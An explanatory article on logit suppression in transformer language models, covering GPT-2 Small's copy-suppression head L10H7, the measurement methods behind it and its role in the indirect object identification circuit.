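# Logit suppression in transformer language models

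## What it means for a component to lower a token's score

Logit suppression occurs when a trained part of a language model lowers the score that the model gives to one possible continuation of a text. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and estimates what comes next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers that each add something to the final estimate. Much of what the layers add raises the score of a plausible continuation, but some parts of the network mainly lower scores that earlier layers have raised.

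Researchers came to this subject after several studies of narrow tasks in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, found attention heads that systematically pushed the model towards the wrong answer. An attention head is a unit within a layer that carries information from one place in the text to another. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced the behaviour of one of these heads, L10H7, to a general function, which is to lower the score of words that the model is about to repeat. The paper uses the term "negative heads" for heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens.

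### Scores, probabilities and loss

A language model handles text as tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. At every position in a text the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, its raw score as the next token. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

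probability of t = exp(logit of t) / sum over all tokens v of exp(logit of v)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change any probability, while adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one prediction, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

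The opening example of McDougall and colleagues is the text "All's fair in love and". A model that has learned the rough pattern that words tend to recur may score a second "love" higher than "war". Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 3 for "love", 2 for "war" and 0 for "peace". The probabilities are then 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If a component lowers the logit of "love" by 2, they become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.

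Whether that helps depends on the next token. The loss falls by 0.94 if the next token is "war" or "peace" and rises by 1.06 if it is "love", so the suppression reduces the average loss when "love" is right in less than about 47% of such cases. Raising the score of "love" by 2 instead would reduce the loss by only 0.29 when "love" is right, because its probability is already high, and would increase the loss by 1.71 when it is wrong.

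The same sum works for any token. Let q be the probability the model gives it, p the share of such cases in which it really comes next, and d the amount by which a component lowers its logit. The average change in loss is

p·d + ln(1 − q + q·exp(−d))

Lowering a token's logit by a very small amount d changes the expected loss by about d·(p − q), where p is how often the token comes next in similar cases and q is the probability the model gives it. A small reduction therefore helps exactly when p is less than q. The best reduction brings the model's probability down to p. If "love" comes next in 30% of cases like this one, the ideal reduction is about 1.7. If it comes next in 60% of them, the ideal reduction is about 0.5, and a reduction of 2 increases the expected loss. A suppressing component therefore has to lower the right token by roughly the right amount.

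When p is less than q, the model is overconfident, meaning that it gives its predictions more probability than the share of them that come true. A model is calibrated when the two agree, so about 70% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. A calibration curve plots the share of predictions that came true at each level of probability the model gave. McDougall and colleagues reduce this curve to a single number by subtracting the line of perfect calibration and measuring how closely the remainder resembles that of a model that always predicts with complete certainty. The result is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a perfectly overconfident one.

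A measure of average calibration combines very different predictions. A model could be overconfident about repeated words and underconfident about everything else, and still look well calibrated overall. Evidence that a component improves average calibration is therefore weaker than evidence that it lowers the scores of the right tokens in the right contexts.

### How a head raises or lowers a logit

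To find which component lowered the logit of "love", we need a way to divide the final logit among components. The usual method comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which begins as a vector representing the token at that position. Each attention head and each MLP layer (a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately) then adds its own vector to the stream. The final residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and all these additions.

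A last matrix, the unembedding, turns that sum into logits. It contains one direction per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its direction with the final vector. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits into one contribution per component. A component raises the logit of "love" if its output points along the direction for "love" and lowers it if its output points the opposite way. LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if the scale is held at its value from the original run.

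For an attention head the contribution divides further. Elhage and colleagues separate two operations that a head carries out independently. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each position up to and including it, and produces a set of attention weights, which are never negative and add up to one. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head adds to the residual stream for each position it attends to. Write Aᵢ for the attention weight on position i, xᵢ for the vector at that position, W_OV for the head's OV matrix and uₜ for the unembedding direction of token t. The head then changes the logit of t by

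Σᵢ Aᵢ · (uₜ · W_OV xᵢ)

Suppose position i holds the token "love" and t is also "love". If the term in brackets is positive, attending to "love" makes "love" more likely as the next token, and the head copies. If the term is negative, attending to it makes "love" less likely, and the head anti-copies. In the example, an early head with a weight of 0.6 on "love" and a bracketed term of +5 would supply the logit of 3. A later head with a weight of 0.5 and a bracketed term of −4 would subtract 2.

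Since attention weights cannot be negative, the OV circuit alone determines the sign of the effect, while the QK circuit determines where and how strongly the head acts. A head with an anti-copying OV circuit that spread its attention evenly would slightly lower the score of every token in the text so far, including many that are about to recur. To be useful, the head also needs a QK circuit that picks out the tokens to which the model has assigned too much probability.

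Researchers can check whether a head copies by examining its weights, without running any text through the model. Multiplying the embedding (the matrix that supplies each token's starting vector), the OV matrix and the unembedding gives a table with one row and one column per token, or about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Its diagonal shows how attending to each token changes that same token's logit. A mostly positive diagonal indicates a copying head, and a mostly negative one indicates an anti-copying head. Elhage and colleagues prefer to use the table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales mixtures of tokens whose proportions it leaves unchanged. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives a score near +1 for copying and near −1 for anti-copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model they examined copied to a significant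 degree.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the eigenvalue test as inconclusive. The eigenvalues add up to the same total as the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues mean copying on average, but a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. The table is also computed as though each position held only its own token, whereas in a running model xᵢ also contains whatever earlier layers have added.

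The separation of the two circuits limits what one head can express. Once a head attends to a token, its effect on the output depends only on that token, not on the token at the current position. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and so must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in one-layer models. In a deeper model, later components could correct them by lowering the scores of the unwanted combinations.

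### Three things that resemble suppression

A component can also reduce confidence by flattening the whole distribution, but this doesn't target a particular token. If a component halves all three logits in the example, "love" becomes less probable but is still the top token. If it instead lowers only the logit for "love" by 2, "war" becomes the top token.

| | love | war | peace | entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
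| Original logits (3, 2, 0) | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| "love" lowered by 2 (1, 2, 0) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| All logits halved (1.5, 1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last column gives the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy rises in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking which logits moved relative to the others. Some neurons in the final layer, called entropy neurons, adjust the spread while barely changing the order of the tokens.

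A component lowers a token's score only relative to other tokens, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 gives the same probabilities as raising every other logit by 2. Either description is reasonable with three tokens, but with 50,257 it is usually much simpler to describe a component that moves one token against all the rest as acting on that one. A natural convention is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before judging whether a component raised or lowered a token's score.

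A repetition penalty differs from learned suppression. The sampler, the program that draws the next token from the model's probabilities, can include a rule that lowers the score of every token already in the text by a fixed amount or factor. A person chooses the rule and its strength, and the sampler applies it after the model has finished computing, whether or not repeating the token would be appropriate. Learned suppression comes from training, is part of the model's weights, and can vary with the context. Experiments on it measure the logits before any sampler changes them.

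Erasure is the hardest case to distinguish from true suppression. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer has far more components than the residual stream has dimensions, so room in the stream should be scarce. They saw hints that some heads and neurons free up room by reading what an earlier component wrote and adding its negative. If the earlier output pointed along a token's direction, the erasing component will appear to lower that token's logit, even though its function is unrelated to the token.

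### The measuring tools and their weaknesses

A model's output shows only the total of all contributions. To see the parts, researchers rely mainly on three techniques.

The logit lens applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, as if the remaining layers added nothing. This gives a provisional set of probabilities for each layer. If "love" has the highest probability after layer 9 but falls behind other tokens after layer 10, something in layer 10 may have suppressed it. The method works reasonably well on GPT-2, but it relies on middle layers representing tokens in the same way as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it often fails to produce plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top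 prediction is often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

The logit lens is also systematically biased. Averaged over many texts, it gives some tokens more probability than the model's final output does. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap is around 4 to 5 bits, while the equivalent gap between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model is 0.0068 bits. This bias is a serious problem for studying suppression, because a token that the lens overstates in the middle layers will seem to fall later even if no component lowered it.

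Belrose and colleagues propose a remedy, the tuned lens, which first passes the vector through a small correction trained separately for each layer to match the model's final output. The tuned lens is far less biased, but because its correction is trained towards the final output, it may already include the average effect of later suppression. The tuned lens could therefore understate how high a token's score was before a later component lowered it.

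Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to a single component's output on a real text, using the formula of the previous sections. It measures the component's direct effect, which is its effect on the logits through the residual stream alone, without passing through later components. Its weakness is that it assumes whatever a component writes stays in the stream until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) shows this assumption failing in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to the output of L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero), and together they remove about 91% of it. Hiding L0H2's output from the value inputs of those heads raised the share left after layer 2's attention heads from 0.12 to 0.91, so the removal is mostly a response to what L0H2 had written.

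Direct logit attribution can be misleading when later heads erase an earlier head's output. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it credits L0H2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". The credit stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence. On ordinary text, the apparent contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads were negatively correlated (−0.70), and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's contribution on average. Anyone who relied on this technique alone might report one head that promotes "bottom" and several later heads that suppress it. The demonstration covers one head in one small model, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing across varied prompts and combining attribution with interventions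 on the model.

One such intervention, mean ablation, replaces a component's output with that component's average over a reference set of texts. The experimenter then compares the model's predictions with the original ones. If the logit of "love" rises when a head is ablated, the head was lowering it. Replacing the output with zeros is cruder. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that later components depend on the usual background signal, so removing it can disrupt them even when the ablated component was irrelevant to the task. Mean ablation preserves that background, but it also preserves any suppression common to the whole reference set. If a head lowers the same token throughout that set, mean ablation would hide the effect.

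Replacing a component's output with its average can still disrupt later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the damage caused by deleting information from the damage caused by inserting a value that later layers process as information about some other text, which they call spoofing. To estimate the size of spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that damages predictions least. They compared ablation methods on indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component of GPT-2 Small, the best constant caused 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. About two thirds of the damage from mean ablation of a typical component on this task is therefore spoofing.

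Ablation can also err in the other direction, because the rest of the model may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer causes another to compensate. Compensation can also occur without a later head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only LayerNorm could respond to the removal. Zeroing the head's output changes the size of the vector that LayerNorm rescales, which can increase one token's lead over another even when the head had been contributing to that lead.

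A narrower version of the experiment substitutes the average for the head's output only in the sum that reaches the unembedding, while all later components still receive the real output. McDougall and colleagues use this version as their baseline for L10H7. It keeps the reactions of later components out of the measurement, but it also leaves out any effect the head has through them.

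## A GPT-2 attention head that suppresses repeated tokens

GPT-2 Small has twelve layers of twelve attention heads, numbered from zero, so L10H7 is the eighth head of the eleventh layer. Ten layers contribute to the prediction before it runs. Most earlier work on such heads used one constructed task at a time. McDougall and colleagues tried to explain what L10H7 does across ordinary web text, using OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Their preprint appeared in October 2023, and the published version of November 2024 has the same main figures and adds tests on larger models.

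"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" concludes that the head's main role is copy suppression, and that this accounts for at least 76.9% of its effect. The paper doesn't claim to explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts in a given context.

### Copying, attention and suppression

The mechanism has three steps. In "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers first raise the logit of "love" as the next token because the word is already in the text. McDougall and colleagues call this prior copying. L10H7's QK circuit responds to the prediction of "love" in the residual stream at "and" by attending strongly to the earlier "love". Its OV circuit then writes a vector that points away from the unembedding direction of "love", which lowers the word's logit and leaves more probability for "war".

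The second step makes the head selective. If no earlier component has predicted "love", the head should attend only weakly to the word and barely change its score.

Similar cases occur in real text. In a passage about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the model was likely to predict a second "Adobe" where the text had "passwords". In another, about a university in Beijing, it was likely to repeat "Beijing" where the text had "Northeastern". In both cases, L10H7 reduced the loss by lowering the repeated word's logit.

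To find out how typical these cases are, McDougall and colleagues ranked next-token predictions by how much the loss rose when they mean-ablated the head's effect. They sampled from the top 5%, which account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. A sampled prediction counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- One of the ten most likely tokens at the head's input, according to the logit lens, already appeared in the text.
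- That token was among the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions. The third is demanding because the vocabulary is large. But the sample contains only the predictions that the head helped most, so the result is weak evidence about the remaining 95% of predictions, which account for the other half of the benefit.

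McDougall and colleagues also separated the head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components. Ablating the direct path raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while ablating the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. Explaining the direct effect would therefore account for most of the head's contribution, which is small on average, as one might expect from one of the model's 144 heads.

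### What the weights show

The examples show how the head behaves on particular texts. To test whether the same mechanism holds across the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues examined the head's weights. They used a table like the one described earlier, which lists each token's predicted effect on every logit.

McDougall and colleagues replaced each token's starting vector in the usual calculation with its "effective embedding", which includes the output of the first MLP layer. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and later layers seem to identify the tokens in the text mainly from that first MLP output. When the researchers subtracted the original embedding just after the first MLP layer, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

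The test of the OV circuit computes how every logit would change if the head attended to a single token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. Because the calculation leaves out whatever earlier layers add, McDougall and colleagues checked it against OpenWebText. In 78.24% of the pairs of positions where the head's attention weight exceeded 10%, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. The weights therefore predict fairly well what the head writes in practice.

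The test of the QK circuit used each token's unembedding direction as the query, to represent a model predicting that token, and compared it with the effective embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest attention score went to the same token. When the model predicts "love", the head would thus attend more to an earlier "love" than to any other word.

GPT-2's embedding and unembedding matrices are the same, so the head might instead be matching similar vectors, which would lead it to attend to earlier copies of the current token. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using effective embeddings for both the query and the key, and the matching token's median rank worsened from 1 to 78. By contrast, for L3H0, a "duplicate token head" that does attend to earlier copies of the current token, the median rank is 2 with effective embeddings for both and about 1,900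 when the query is an unembedding direction. The weights of L10H7 therefore seem suited to finding tokens that the model predicts, at least when the inputs are this simple.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues also tested how much of L10H7's effect would remain if they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They called this method copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

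One part restricts what the head can write. Using the earlier notation, the head's output from position i is rᵢ = Aᵢ · W_OV xᵢ. If ûᵢ is the unembedding direction of the token at that position, scaled to length one, CSPA replaces rᵢ with

min(0, ûᵢ · rᵢ) · ûᵢ

This keeps only the part of the output that lowers the attended token's logit, and sets the output to zero if it would have raised that logit.

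The other part limits which positions the head can write from. It keeps the output from the 5% of earlier tokens that are most likely to come next according to the logit lens, and replaces the output from all other positions with its average. In a text of 200 tokens, ten positions would remain. For "All's fair in love and", this is meant to keep the push against "love" and discard the rest.

To compare the model's predictions before and after an ablation, McDougall and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(t) is the original probability of token t and π′(t) is its probability after the ablation, the divergence is

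D = sum over all tokens t of π(t) · ln(π(t) / π′(t))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText, once for CSPA and once for a full mean ablation of the head's direct effect, and defined

effect explained = 1 − (average D under CSPA / average D under mean ablation)

A score of 100% would mean that copy suppression reproduces the head's whole direct effect, and 0% would mean that keeping only copy suppression is no better than ablating the head. L10H7 scored 76.9%. Restricting only the positions gave 95.2%, and restricting only the output gave 81.1%, so most of the shortfall comes from output other than copy suppression. In the 1% of predictions most changed by mean ablation, the score was 88.1%.

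The 76.9% figure is based on KL divergence, so it is not the share of the logit changes that CSPA reproduces. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the logits, so a fairly large error can still leave a high score. In the earlier three-token example, a component lowers the logit of "love" by 2. An approximation that lowered it by only 1 would miss half of the change and still score about 76%. Errors on real text will have a different pattern, but the example suggests interpreting the percentage with some caution.

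### Where the explanation falls short

McDougall and colleagues report several results that weaken the headline figure, including one from measuring loss instead of KL divergence. By the net change in loss, CSPA recovers 82% of the head's effect, slightly more than by KL divergence. But in a net change, errors that raise the loss on some predictions can cancel errors that lower it on others. By the absolute size of each change, CSPA recovers only 45%, so it reproduces the head's average benefit much better than its effect on individual predictions.

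The choice of measure accounts for some of this gap. When the head changes the logit of a correct token that has a very low probability, the loss can change noticeably while the KL divergence barely moves, because the divergence weights each token by its original probability. CSPA is also likely to discard such effects, because it keeps only the positions of tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. Among the 1% of predictions with the largest changes in loss, CSPA recovered 73.3% of the absolute change, so it performs worst on predictions where the head has little effect on the loss.

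L10H7 also harms almost as many predictions as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Two of the model's heads, L8H10 and L9H5, harm the majority but still reduce the loss on average, because their gains on the rest are larger. The selected examples give too favourable a picture of L10H7, since on many texts the repeated word is correct or the suppression is too strong.

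A more serious problem is that many other heads score above 50% when McDougall and colleagues apply CSPA to them. L10H7 has the highest score of the heads in the last three layers, as it should if the method measures copy suppression. But if heads with different roles can reach 50%, then L10H7's 76.9% is less distinctive than it would be against a baseline near zero, and the gap between L10H7 and ordinary late heads matters more than the score itself.

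The largest gap in the explanation is what determines which tokens the head attends to. CSPA takes the head's attention weights from the normal run of the model, so it tests only what the head writes after attending to a token. McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding direction, and left the head's output unrestricted. This preserved 25% of the head's effect, but it should have preserved most of it if the head responded only to how strongly the model predicted each token.

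Many of the failures involved proper nouns. The real head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the restricted version did. McDougall and colleagues then let the query include the directions of related words, and fitted a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. The result on held-out text rose to 61%. This was a considerable improvement, but it required about 100,000 fitted numbers, and a fitted constant for a token such as "Adobe" doesn't explain why the head should favour it.

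The adjusted version still had a KL divergence of at least 0.1 from the original model in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of the 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think the head is still doing copy suppression in these cases, but their approximation misses it. The part of the query perpendicular to the unembedding direction also tends to matter on the same prompts as the part along it, which supports their view because it would be unlikely if the two parts served separate functions. The researchers don't know what the perpendicular part represents.

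The discrepancy on the other side of the comparison is smaller. When the head was most useful, the tokens it attended to most had an average attention weight of 0.21. This weight fell by a median of 0.09 when the head could read only the token's effective embedding at those positions. A better approximation, which passed each token through the earlier layers without information from the surrounding text, reduced the median drop to 0.06.

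I think the evidence for the third step is considerably stronger than the evidence for the second. The weights, the behaviour on real text and the ablation all indicate that L10H7 usually lowers the logit of a token it attends to. The head clearly attends to tokens that the model predicts, but the strength of the prediction in the unembedding direction explains only part of its attention.

### Function words and related word forms

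The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words, such as "of", "the", "that", "their", "in" and "to". McDougall and colleagues counted 3,724 tokens, about 7% of the vocabulary, as escaping suppression. In a sample of these, they found adverbs and connectives such as "utterly" and "Before", and few nouns.

This pattern fits the idea that the head corrects excessive copying. Once "Adobe" has appeared in a text, it is much more likely to appear again, and a model that has learned this could easily overestimate the chance that it comes next. An earlier "the" provides almost no such information, because "the" is common in nearly every text, so there should be little excessive copying of it for a later head to correct. However, the pattern doesn't establish why the head exists. Function words also have shorter unembedding vectors than average in GPT-2 Small, and McDougall and colleagues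 find the pattern compatible with all of their theories.

Suppression also extends to other forms of the attended word. In 42% of the pairs of positions, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one. McDougall and colleagues counted two tokens as related if they differed in capitalisation, a leading space or a plural ending, shared a root, or came from different ways of splitting the same word into tokens.

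| Text before the prediction | Attended token | Suppressed token | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's private prisons … the biggest private | "prisons" | "prison" | "-" |
| SteamVR (formerly known as OpenVR), Valve's alternate | "VR" | "VR" with a leading space | "reality" |
| Berkeley to offer course … university of | "keley" | "Berkeley" | "California" |
| Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully | "Wrap" | "wrapping" | "sealing" |

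Related tokens have similar unembedding directions, so lowering one token's logit tends to lower the other's. This similarity can't fully explain the drops, though. The average cosine similarity between the attended token and the related token whose logit fell most was 0.520 (1 means the same direction). If the head wrote only in the direction opposite the attended token's unembedding vector, the logit of a related token with an unembedding vector of the same length would fall by about half as much. The logits of these related tokens fell by more than the attended token's, so the head must also write in other directions. CSPA discards that part of the output, which may account for some of the effect it fails to recover.

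McDougall and colleagues suggest the name "semantic copy suppression" for this behaviour. The name is somewhat broader than the evidence, since their rules match different forms of one word but wouldn't match "jail" with "prison".

### The second suppressing head

GPT-2 Small has another head of this kind, L11H10, in its final layer. L10H7 is one layer earlier, so when it lowers the logit of "love", the residual stream that reaches L11H10 contains a weaker prediction of "love", and L11H10 has less to suppress.

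McDougall and colleagues measured the interaction between L10H7 and L11H10 by hiding L10H7's output from all later components while leaving it in the final sum. L11H10 should then respond as though nothing had yet suppressed the prediction, so the model should lower the same token twice. The average loss rose by 0.0016. When L11H10 received L10H7's real output and only the other components didn't, the loss rose by 0.0008. L11H10 therefore accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss. The KL divergence fell only slightly, from 0.0032 to 0.0030, which the researchers found surprising and didn't explain.

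Ablating L10H7 entirely is a poor way to measure its importance because L11H10 often compensates for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

### Effects on entropy and calibration

Most attention heads in GPT-2 Small reduce the entropy of the final distribution, as expected of components that help the model settle on a few likely tokens. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's contribution by subtracting its output from the final sum and recalculating the entropy. L10H7 stood out most, and it raised the entropy, as a head usually does when it lowers the score of a leading candidate. L11H10 and L8H10, another negative head, were also noticeable.

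They also tested calibration by removing each head's direct effect and recalculating the overconfidence score described earlier. Most heads increase overconfidence, but L10H7 and the two other negative heads reduce it. L10H7 again has the largest effect.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. According to the text, removing L10H7's direct effect is enough to turn the model from overconfident on the whole to underconfident. But the plot of the same experiment shows L10H7 reducing overconfidence, so removing it should make the model more confident. The plot agrees with the entropy result and with the mechanism, so the text probably has the direction reversed. Either way, one head out of 144 seems to have enough influence to change the sign of the model's average miscalibration.

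These results establish an effect of the head but leave open whether training favoured the head because of that effect. Suppressing excessive copying would improve average calibration even if training favoured the head only because it reduced errors on repeated words.

### Anti-induction heads

Copy suppression also offers an explanation for anti-induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the head attends from the second "Marie" to "Curie" and raises the logit of "Curie". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied these heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attended to the same place but lowered the token's logit. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads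 and listed them as unexplained. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

Under copy suppression, such heads don't have to search for a repeated sequence just to predict that it won't continue, which would be strange. An induction head raises the logit of "Curie", and a later head responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "Curie" and lowering its logit. There was already some evidence in GPT-2 Small connecting this behavior to the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model chooses between two names. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the task, reported that the heads working against the correct name also worked against the correct next token in repeated random sequences.

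McDougall and colleagues measured how much heads from several model families directly lowered the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences, and how much they lowered the logit of the correct name in the IOI task. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads with positive scores on both. In their preprint, L10H7 had the highest score on both.

Sentences in the IOI task don't contain a repeated sequence that ends in the correct name, so a head that only detected repeated sequences would be unlikely to suppress that name. Copy suppression would explain both behaviours, because in both tasks earlier components have predicted a token that is already in the text.

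The correspondence is incomplete, though. In a later comparison, McDougall and colleagues replaced the IOI task with ordinary web text, using positions where the model's top prediction already appeared in the context. They found no heads that suppressed in one setting and copied in the other, but some heads suppressed only on web text and others only in repeated random sequences. Copy suppression seems a good explanation for the heads that suppress in both settings, but those that suppress only in random sequences may need a different explanation.

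### Copy suppression in other models

L10H7, in the 2019 model GPT-2, is an unusually clear example of a copy suppression head. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists these heads as a type alongside induction heads and "successor heads", which handle ordered series. The evidence for copy suppression heads in other models is less detailed than the evidence for L10H7.

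The closest replication is in GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model in the family, where McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head. The two heads that most clearly matched predicted tokens to earlier copies were among the three that worked most strongly against the correct name in the IOI task. As in GPT-2 Small, the same heads stood out in both the weights and the behaviour.

They also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Unlike GPT-2, Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices and was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Copy suppression therefore doesn't require dropout or a shared embedding and unembedding matrix. The largest Pythia model in which they observed it has over six billion parameters.

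McDougall and colleagues extended the behavioural tests to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. Both contain heads that suppress repeated tokens in web text. The clearest examples are L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model. Their direct effects are much smaller than those of the strongest heads in the smaller models tested earlier. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression across more of them. The results are consistent with this, but a smaller effect per head could also mean that the model does less copy suppression in total, and measurements of individual heads can't distinguish the two explanations.

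In Llama-2, the heads' direct effects on the IOI task were smaller still, and the heads didn't separate into one group that supported the correct name and another that opposed it. McDougall and colleagues conclude that these models probably perform the task differently. They don't have a mechanistic account of suppression in Llama-2, so the finding that 76.9% of L10H7's effect is copy suppression doesn't necessarily apply to those models.

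More recently, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined three fully trained Pythia models on a task with a correct name and a repeated, wrong one. In each model, the study replaced every head's output with its average, one head at a time, and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the model's preference for the correct name. It then measured what that head did at the final position in the unmodified model.

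| Model | Selected head | Mean attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name | Direct output projection for the repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | −2.10 |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | −7.27 |

All three heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit. The weakest head is in the mid-sized model, so strength doesn't steadily increase or decrease with model size. The measurements don't establish that the attention depends on an earlier prediction of the name, which copy suppression in the full sense requires.

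The Pythia heads help the model answer correctly by lowering the logit of the wrong name. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 instead makes the answer less certain, because it lowers the logit of the correct name after earlier heads have raised it.

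## Suppression in the task of choosing between two names

L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary" at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", even though "Mary" is the right answer. To understand why a generally useful head does this, we need to know how GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues traced the process through 26 attention heads. They call these heads a circuit, meaning the part of a model that carries out a particular task.

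They tested the model on sentences built from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference (the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name) averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. But the correct name's average probability was only 49%, so words other than the two names often received substantial probability. That may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, since the correct name can score higher than the repeated name but lower than some other word.

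### From the repeated name to the answer

In effect, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. These are its main heads:

| Heads | Where they act | Where they attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads: L0H1, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
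| Previous token heads: L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | first "John" | record that "went" follows "John" |
| Induction heads: L5H5, L6H9 | second "John" | "went" | produce the same signal as the duplicate token heads by another route |
| S-inhibition heads: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads: L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
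| Negative name mover heads: L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |

Of the other eleven heads, three are weaker versions of the duplicate token and induction heads, and eight are backup heads that matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching. They ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the original run along a single route, such as from that head to the queries of the name movers. If the logit difference fell sharply, the route was important for choosing the correct name.

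The name movers placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, but they generally copy whichever name they attend to. When the researchers used the model's weights to simulate a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover that attended to "John" would therefore raise the logit of "John" as readily as it raises that of the correct name.

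The S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause (here "John"), prevent this. They write information at the final "to" that becomes part of the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced this information for all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

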